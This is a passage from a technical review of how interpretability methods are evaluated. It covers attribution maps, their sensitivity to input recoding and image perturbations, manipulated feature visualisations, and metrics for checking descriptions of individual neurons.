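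Shah and colleagues conclude that a gradient map marks places where the digit appears in other images of the dataset, as well as where it appears in this one, and they call this feature leakage. They also prove a version of it for images with $d$ blocks, where the class signal is always in one of the first $d/2$ and every other block contains only weak noise. Among infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, at least one that separates the classes by the widest possible margin has a gradient of the same size $c > 0$ in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest.

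The same thing happens with a sum. Suppose an input has ten numbers, where one of the first five is 1 or $-1$ and the rest are 0. The sum of the first five always gives the class, and its gradient is 1 for each of them. The gradient is correct, because raising any of those numbers would raise the score, but it doesn't show which one determined the class of a given input. Multiplying the gradient by the input would show this here, because the other numbers are zero, but the patch in BlockMNIST is not blank.

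Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, did much better. Their gradients marked only the digit, and their DiffROAR values were positive on all four real datasets. This may be a reason to train networks that way, but it does not make the gradient maps of ordinary networks more reliable.

### Cues with a known answer

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) applies a similar design to photographs. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. They resized each object to between a third and a half of the scene and placed it at random. Ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pair, gave 100,000 images. The same images can be used to train one network to classify the object and another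 to classify the scene. Every object appears in every type of scene, so a dog's presence doesn't help identify the scene, and the dog's pixels should matter more to the first network than to the second.

They could also adjust how useful an object was for identifying the scene. If dogs appear in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, a dog identifies the scene. If dogs appear in three of the ten scene classes, a dog only narrows the choice to three, and if they appear in all ten, a dog doesn't help. A good attribution method should give the dog a lower score as it becomes more common across scenes. According to Shah and colleagues, the results show that several popular methods are more likely than the plain gradient to mark features that don't matter.

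These tests compare scores but don't establish what any one score should be, because a network might make some use of an object it doesn't need. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) made sure the network had to use the planted cue by first reassigning the labels to weaken their connection with the images' original content, then adding a cue, such as a watermark, that matched the new labels.

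The strength of this design is easy to calculate for two classes. Suppose a coin toss decides each label, and the watermark always shows the result. On any image where changing the watermark wouldn't change the network's answer, the network is right half the time. If the answer does depend on the watermark for a share $u$ of the images, the network's accuracy is therefore at most

$$u + \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}$$

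A network with 95 per cent accuracy must be relying on the watermark in at least 90 per cent of images.

Zhou and colleagues then check how much of the attribution falls inside the area the watermark changed. The baseline is the share that random scores would put there, which is about 4 per cent if the watermark covers 4 per cent of the image. But attribution outside the area isn't always a mistake, because a network might recognise a pale watermark by its contrast with the surrounding pixels.

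*AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole setting synthetic to avoid uncertainty about what the network learned. The paper presents such settings as a laboratory check to run before using a method in practice, and acknowledges that they may look primitive next to real datasets and the networks trained on them. If a method fails the check, the failure can't be blamed on uncertainty about what the network learned, but a method that passes could still fail on a large trained network.

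Planting cues in real photographs allows tests on the kind of networks people use, but the planted cues may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A pasted dog has a sharp outline and doesn't fit its background, so attribution methods might find it more easily than a natural cue such as a slight difference in lighting between two hospitals' scans. A faint watermark could be harder to find than most natural cues.

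### Finding bugs with attribution maps

Attribution maps are often meant to help someone find a fault in a model, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults and checked whether the maps revealed them. They put two of the four faults in the training data, by making the background spuriously correlate with the class and by mislabelling some examples. For the third, they reset some of the model's weights to random values, and for the fourth, they tested the model on images unlike those it had learned from.

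The maps revealed the spurious background but didn't reliably reveal wrong labels. Maps from methods that alter the backward pass hardly changed when the higher layers lost their trained weights, as expected from the proofs of Sixt and colleagues. In some settings, maps for the unfamiliar images looked much like those from a model trained on images of that kind, so an engineer who inspected them could easily have missed that the images were unlike the model's training data.

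They also asked 54 people to identify defective models using attribution maps. The participants mostly failed and relied on the models' predictions instead of the maps. A wrong prediction is a good sign of a defect, but people can see it without a map.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a planted spurious correlation of the same type to examine whether faithfulness tests can help people choose a method for debugging. SmoothGrad-Squared applied to Integrated Gradients did better than Integrated Gradients alone on the paper's own tests, which made it the most promising choice for finding the fault. The combination had also scored higher than plain Integrated Gradients on ROAR, but perhaps partly because it tends to remove whole objects, so the agreement is only weak support for the combination.

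In these debugging tests, the people judging the maps knew which cue to look for, but someone auditing a real model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) therefore trained models that relied on a planted cue and tested whether explanations would reveal it to a person who didn't know what it was. They found that explanations often work for a cue the user already suspects but work poorly for one that nobody expects.

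The difficulty was worst for cues without a clear location, such as a blurred background. If a network relies on blur, a map can at most highlight the background, which a viewer could take to mean that the network uses the grass or the sky. The maps also sometimes highlighted the cue when the model did not rely on it, so an auditor checking for a suspected cue could wrongly conclude that a sound model uses it.

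## Changing the explanation while the model's behaviour stays the same

The randomisation tests change a model and check whether its explanations change too. The reverse test keeps the model's behaviour the same and checks whether the explanations also stay the same. If a method gives different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every image, the difference must come from something other than behaviour.

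Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a similar axiom, under which networks with identical outputs for all inputs must get identical attributions. That axiom is too strict for someone who wants to know how two networks compute the same answer differently, but hardly anyone wants an attribution map to depend on whether the software stores black as 0 or as −1.

### Recoding the input

Programmers often add a constant to their data before training. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that this harmless step can change an attribution map completely. Take a model that multiplies its two inputs by the weights (1, 2) and adds a bias. Then add 10 to the second input of every example, and lower the bias by 20 to compensate:

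| | Original | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (3, 11) |
| Bias | 0 | −20 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 2) | (3, 22) |

The second input used to score less than the first and now scores seven times as much, although the model behaves as before. Switching a temperature reading from Celsius to kelvins would have the same effect. In a deep network, only the first layer's biases need to change. If $m$ is the constant added to the input, each first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gets the new bias $b - w \cdot m$.

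With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients scores also change from (3, 2) to (3, 22), because zero represents a different input after the recoding. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, since the recoded model outputs −20 at the baseline and the scores correctly add up to 25. If the user moves the baseline to (0, 10) along with the data, the scores return to (3, 2).

Kindermans and colleagues compared two versions of an MNIST classifier, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps for both. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps, because zero means black in the first version and white in the second. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

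A black baseline also fails when the constant added to the inputs is a picture. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint hand-drawn cat to every image and adjusted the model's biases to cancel it. The cat then appeared in the explanations of a digit from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, although it could not have affected the classification. Adding the cat to the baseline as well would have removed it from the Integrated Gradients map, but the user would have to know about the change. PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from correlations in the data, was unaffected. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data would undo a shift like this but not every possible transformation. They also point out that a similar error might go unnoticed in an audio or language model, where it would be less obvious than a cat in a map of a digit.

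### Adding the same amount to every logit

The gradient passes this test but fails a similar one at the other end of the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the same function $g(x)$ is added to every logit $f_i(x)$, it cancels:

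$$\frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. Suppose a two-class classifier has logits $x_1$ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (1, 0). Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes it to (1, 5), so $x_2$ now looks five times as important as $x_1$, although the probabilities don't depend on $x_2$.

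*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG-19. After a change of this type, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

Explaining a probability, the loss or the difference between two logits can avoid the problem. In the example, the gradient of the difference is (1, 0) both before and after the change. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradient of the loss can also change a lot while the loss barely changes. Adding a ripple such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. When a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are also close to zero, so noise left over from training can dominate the map. Benchmark results don't establish which output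 is best to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that GradCAM and related methods did better with probabilities, Integrated Gradients and related methods did better with logits, and results for gradient methods varied.

If training leaves $g$ free, it is puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look orderly at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. If all classes are equally common, one can read the logits as defining a probability density over images,

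$$p(x \mid y = i) \propto e^{f_i(x)}$$

and the logit gradient then points towards images that are more typical of class $i$. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term in the loss that brought this density closer to the real data or moved it further away. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Gradients from the network with the better density did better than those of an ordinary network, and gradients from the network with the worse density did worst.

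Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. Gradients from the network with the better density worked better than the ordinary network's own, perhaps only because they are less noisy, but the result also fits the idea that gradients partly describe the data rather than the decision. Improving the density reduced accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent in the main experiment, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a good density. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

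### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed, unlike the recodings above, and changed the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice and the predicted class stayed the same. On 512 ImageNet photographs, they compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change. Randomly adding 8 to or subtracting 8 from each pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, brought the average overlap below 30 per cent for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disturb the map of pixel scores had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a lorry, one such change moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the lorry. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

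The figure for random changes overstates how much the maps change. A thousand pixels are only about 2 per cent of a typical ImageNet input, so the overlap can fall sharply when the highlights move by a pixel or two. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact.

They blame the large number of inputs, and illustrate this with a model that applies a curved function $q$ to a weighted sum, $S = q(w \cdot x)$. A small change $\delta$ in the input alters each gradient score by the proportion

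$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\; q''(w \cdot x)}{q'(w \cdot x)}$$

If $d$ weights each have size $1/\sqrt{d}$ and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, then $w \cdot \delta = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so moving each by 0.01 makes $w \cdot \delta$ almost 4. However, every score in this model changes by the same proportion, so a normalised map would not change. The map can change only if the model combines neurons with different weights.

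Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their explanation maps matched a target of the researchers' choice. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat without visibly changing the photograph. This worked for six explanation methods, including Guided Backpropagation and LRP, on 100 photographs each. VGG-16 classified every image as before, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

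They explain this by the shape of the surfaces on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is always perpendicular to such a surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. For example, these surfaces have a sharp corner for the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Its output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second.

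Dombrowski and colleagues round off these corners by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve, $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which is close to the ReLU when $\beta$ is large. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and $d(p, p_0)$ the distance between two inputs measured along the surface. As long as the gradient doesn't get too close to zero,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

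where $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $\beta$ therefore limits how far the map can move. The theorem covers only the gradient, but in experiments, computing the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network with $\beta$ around 1 brought back roughly the original maps for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation. Dombrowski and colleagues could still manipulate the smoothed maps directly, but much less successfully.

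Smoothing makes the attribution map stable, but the map is then accurate for the smoothed function rather than the one the user asked about. In the example, setting $\beta = 1$ makes the gradients at the two points nearly identical, at (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). But the smoothed function outputs about 1.70 at both points, while the original outputs 1.01.

### Whether a faithful map should be stable

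The two gradients of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ are also both correct. At (1.01, 1), a slight increase in $x_1$ raises the output, and at (1, 1.01) it doesn't. A method that gave both points the same map would be wrong about at least one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this, and write that the gradient works as it should and that the fragility is in the network.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) build on this objection in *Rethinking Robustness*, arguing that tests of stability should not treat two images as similar just because they look alike to a person. In one of their examples, adding noise of at most 0.05 to an image's pixels made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. A stable attribution map would be suspicious when the network's outputs are this unstable. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close together and have nearly the same logit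 for the predicted class. They train a small image generator to produce such inputs and measure how much the maps differ between them.

Kiourti and colleagues tried this on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an older measure did not. On the X-rays, the older measure ranked Guided Backpropagation third for the well-trained network and last for the badly trained one. They take the consistent ranking as a sign that their measure evaluates the method and not the network.

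But requiring similar logits doesn't fully separate the two. The two points in the $\max$ example are close together and have exactly the same output, so they would count as similar, and the measure would penalise the gradient even though it is correct. Dombrowski and colleagues had also kept the outputs nearly constant. The faithfulness results also suggest caution about rewarding stability. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but agreed least with what happened when Kiourti and colleagues removed inputs, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but agreed better. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether stability and faithfulness trade off against each other.

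The objection therefore applies to the image changes of Ghorbani and Dombrowski, where an unstable map may accurately reflect an unstable gradient. Such a map is still a poor guide for a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy. The objection doesn't apply to recoded inputs or shifted logits, because every image keeps the same probabilities and the maps therefore have no difference in behaviour to reflect.

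### Replacing the picture of a unit

Feature visualisations, the images optimised to activate a unit, can also change while behaviour stays almost the same. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) modified Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, so that visualising a unit in the last layer produced another unit's visualisation or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

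A developer can change a network's feature visualisations without changing how it responds to photographs, because the optimisation that produces them starts from random noise and never generates anything like a photograph along the way. The network can therefore respond to the synthetic images in one way and to photographs in another. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that outside auditors should not rely on feature visualisations, since a developer could use such changes to hide what a model does.

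The new pictures are accurate in one sense, because the modified units do respond strongly to them. They mislead only someone who takes them to show what activates the units in photographs, which is how people normally use such pictures.

### Synthetic images in an ordinary network

Few networks are deliberately modified, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They visualised the units of the last layer, each of which stands for a known class. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity with rank correlations between activations, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

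In the first two thirds of the layers, the result was close to 0, meaning that the picture of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence. Low scores in the earliest layers are weak evidence against the visualisations, since Geirhos and colleagues agree that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colours and edges. Low scores in the middle layers are stronger evidence, because researchers describe those layers as responding to parts of objects. But the main test covers only the last layer's units, in one network and with one visualisation method. Visualisations of units in the middle layers might do better.

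Any photograph passes the test, but photographs that strongly activate a unit can still give a wrong impression of what that unit usually responds to.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could learn from a perfect visualisation. They assume that the user sees the inputs at which a unit's activation $f$ is lowest and highest, knows both values, and wants to predict $f(x)$ for a new input $x$. If the user guesses the midpoint between the two values, the error is at most half the range. They prove that for neural networks in general, no way of using the visualisation guarantees a smaller error.

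The proof constructs two functions with the same visualisation and very different values in between. For a single input between 0 and 1, one function can stay near 0 until $x = 1/2$ and then climb to 1, while the other climbs almost to 1 by $x = 1/2$ and then levels off. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at $x = 1/2$ one is near its minimum and the other near its maximum. Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

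| What the user knows about $f$ | Can the user predict $f(x)$? | Can the user tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It always rises or always falls with its inputs | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
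| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

We can check the row for several inputs with the functions $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, where both inputs are between 0 and 1. Both functions are lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1.

This example depends on how the visualisation handles large pixel values. With the penalty $\lambda\|I\|^2$ that Simonyan and colleagues used, and no limits on the pixels, the best image for a linear function with weights $w$ is $w/(2\lambda)$, which reveals the weights up to a known factor. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this kind could make linear functions predictable. This theorem, like the one on complete attribution methods, concerns the worst-case function, so it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead people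 about networks trained on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit but not to confirm them. They also recommend always looking at real images alongside the visualisations. People in an earlier experiment had found real images more informative than the visualisations.

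## Checking neuron descriptions against neuron activity

Most neuron descriptions are based on the real inputs that activate a unit most, rather than on synthetic images. Such a description predicts when the unit will be active on other inputs, which anyone with access to the network can check. Several groups have done so and found that many descriptions that fitted the top examples well failed on other inputs.

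### One neuron and four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. BERT's last layer summarises each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

In each of three datasets, for example, the text that most activated neuron 221 suggested a clear concept, but the three concepts were unrelated. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated it most asked what particular songs mean. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples all began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. The top examples from novels described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

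To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Some of the top examples were for single neurons and others were for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 neurons.

| Ten sentences chosen as | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
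|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With 20 successes in 25 sets, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 61 to 91 per cent, so neurons could be somewhat more or less meaningful than random directions. But the gap between both groups and the random sentences is too large to be due to chance. A clear pattern in ten top examples is poor evidence that a neuron stands for a concept, because a random mixture of neurons produces such patterns about as often.

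The result might not hold for every kind of neuron. BERT's 768 numbers are the output of a whole layer. Inside a layer, each neuron's value passes separately through a non-linear function, which could make single neurons more meaningful than mixtures of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined earlier layers only informally.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the collections, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators. The four collections occupy such separate regions of the 768-dimensional space that a simple classifier could tell them apart. The top examples from two collections can therefore come from unrelated regions even when they activate a neuron equally strongly.

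BERT also places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences that lie furthest in some direction are often neighbours, so what they share may be a feature of their neighbourhood rather than of the direction. In the same way, a country's northernmost towns might share an industry such as fishing, but that doesn't make latitude a measure of fishing. The researchers compared the distances among top examples with the distances from those examples to their nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant, but scores this close to zero hardly establish that the patterns come mainly from local geometry.

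Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40.

BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it might represent a concept. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no associated direction. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only within a single collection of sentences. A global concept becomes more common along its direction in every collection. To look for the last two kinds, they sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. A random ordering would produce a steady trend with probability $2/5!$, or 1.7 per cent. Within one collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend. Fewer than 2 per cent did so in all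 four collections, which is still far above chance for four collections. Global directions seem to exist, but top examples are a poor way to find them because each sentence also contains much that is unrelated to the direction.

They advise testing every description on several datasets. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) offer a more formal check in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measure stability with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, and they report a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. But resampling one dataset cannot show what would happen on another, so this check would not by itself have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

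### An audit of 300 high-scoring descriptions

Bills and colleagues scored their automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, so a user could choose to trust only the best. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether the high-scoring descriptions could be trusted. About 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of these.

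They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every word or phrase that fits, and on nothing else. To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and put each into a sentence. For the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the description. This gives two measures:

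$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fitting and active}}{\text{fitting}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{fitting and active}}{\text{active}}$$

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the original descriptions contained information about their neurons, but they were very often wrong. The neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday. The one described as responding to four-digit years was active on 1959 and in a sentence about revamping a website, but not on 2003.

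Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the description covered most of the neuron's strongest activity. Faint activity on unrelated words would therefore lower recall without contradicting that claim. The low threshold doesn't explain the low precision, though, because with a stricter one, even fewer of the words that fit the description would count as active.

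Pooling neurons with similar descriptions didn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 16 such neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so a user could not have picked out the best descriptions in this group by their scores. The score may still be useful over its full range, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range are usually weak.

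Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can score so well. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random. The top five all contain "2000", so only a random text could reveal the mistake. If "2001" appears in 0.1 per cent of texts, the chance that at least one of the five contains it is

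$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

or half a per cent. It would take 693 random texts to have an even chance of finding the mistake. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by generating test cases from the description itself, so about half of them would contain "2001".

The test by Huang and colleagues depends on how one reads the descriptions. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions from Bills and colleagues contain the vague phrase "related to". Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of the test, but they doubt that ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons and suggest that a programming language might be better.

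### Which scores can detect a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues examined which other ways of scoring neuron descriptions could detect such mistakes. They showed that 19 existing evaluation methods all compare two lists of numbers, one recording how active the unit is on each input and the other how well each input fits the description. The second list can come from labelled data, human raters or a language model. The metric is the formula that compares the two lists.

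Their "pet" neuron, which is active on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals, shows how much the metric matters:

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Dog" fits two of the three active images, so its recall is 2/3, and its precision is 1 because the neuron is active on every dog. "Animal" fits all three active images, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 1/2 because the neuron is active on only half the animals. "Pet" scores 1 on both measures, which ties it with "dog" on precision and with "animal" on recall, so both measures are needed to tell it apart from the other two.

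Raters who see only a neuron's top examples can measure only a description's recall, which is the share of the neuron's activating inputs that the description covers. For example, if a neuron responds only to pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" both fit its top examples. Showing raters more pets would not help them choose between the two, because they would need to see animals that don't activate the neuron.

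Oikarinen and colleagues built a test for each of the two failures. The missing-labels test starts from a correct description and randomly deletes half of its labels, as if the description had become too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, as if it had become too broad. A sensible metric should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units, both in simulations and on real units from vision and language models.

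The difficulty is that many units are rarely active. Take an ideal neuron that is fully active on one input in 10,000 and silent on the rest, with a description that fits exactly those inputs. Every metric in the following table then starts at 1, and the definitions give these values after each change:

| Metric | Half the labels missing | As many false labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
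| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the description and the neuron agree. They agree on nearly all inputs simply because the neuron is nearly always inactive. AUC is the probability that a random active input fits the description better than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. A few false labels barely change AUC because there are thousands of inactive inputs. The mean activation difference compares the neuron's average activity on inputs that fit the description with its average on those that don't. Deleting labels barely changes this difference, for much the same reason.

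Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Two gave inconclusive results and the other 11 failed. Correlation passed only when the inputs were an ordinary sample. When half of the inputs were top examples, as in the method of Bills and colleagues, it detected the extra labels for only about 60 per cent of real units. Too many top examples make correlation behave like recall, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues had found.

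A second experiment used units whose function is known, such as the outputs of a classifier, and checked whether each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When half the examples were top-activating ones, correlation scored only 0.66, about the same as recall. Cosine similarity came second, but Oikarinen and colleagues are wary of it because it is very sensitive to a unit's average activity.

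The metrics that pass can require very large samples. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 50,000 inputs will contain about five that activate it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) still estimates the correlation over all inputs, but looks for efficient ways to do so with paid raters. For image models, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) instead constructs inputs that show the proposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds. This avoids the need for a large sample, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests built on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow. Pictures of dogs would confirm "dog" for the pet neuron, because the test would not show that it also responds to cats.

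### Neurons that respond to several things

A description is especially likely to be too narrow when the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which changing the neuron's activity must also affect the model's behaviour for each concept. Some polysemanticity may come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

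Suppose a neuron responds equally often to cats and to cars. The description "cat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so a metric that passes the missing-labels test would show that the description is incomplete. But if cats activate the neuron slightly more strongly than cars, the top examples may contain only cats, and anyone who writes or checks the description from those examples would miss the cars. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports this problem in learned features of language models, where the description largely depends on which pattern dominates the top examples. It addresses the problem by sampling inputs from the whole range of activations and grouping them by the parts of the network that caused each activation.

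The difficulty persists in newer models. *DUNE* (2026) gives three example neurons from Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, whose descriptions had automated scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron whose description scored highest responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates one neuron from an image model with its top four photographs and with pictures from three synthesis methods. The photographs show unrelated things, and the synthetic pictures vary drastically between methods. These examples don't show what share of neurons behave this way.

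Counts of polysemantic neurons depend heavily on the definition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most active 30 per cent for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the most active sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent, well above the 30 per cent expected by chance. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would belong to both sets without having two unrelated meanings.

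Some neurons may not respond to anything that words capture well. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, adapted feature visualisation to text by optimising an input vector without requiring it to be a real word. For 924 BERT neurons, the optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the most activating real word produced 1.3, about 3 per cent as much. They conclude that words do not capture what these neurons encode, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because BERT never receives such vectors in ordinary use. Even the nearest real words were far from these vectors, so no sentence may be able to cause the other 97 per cent of the activation. The test also used single words out of context, though many neurons may respond to phrases.

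### Several descriptions for each neuron

Writing several descriptions of a neuron can help when one is too narrow. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorts them by meaning into five groups, and has a language model describe each group. The method tests each description by generating new texts that fit it and measuring how often they activate the neuron more strongly than control texts do, with 0.5 being chance.

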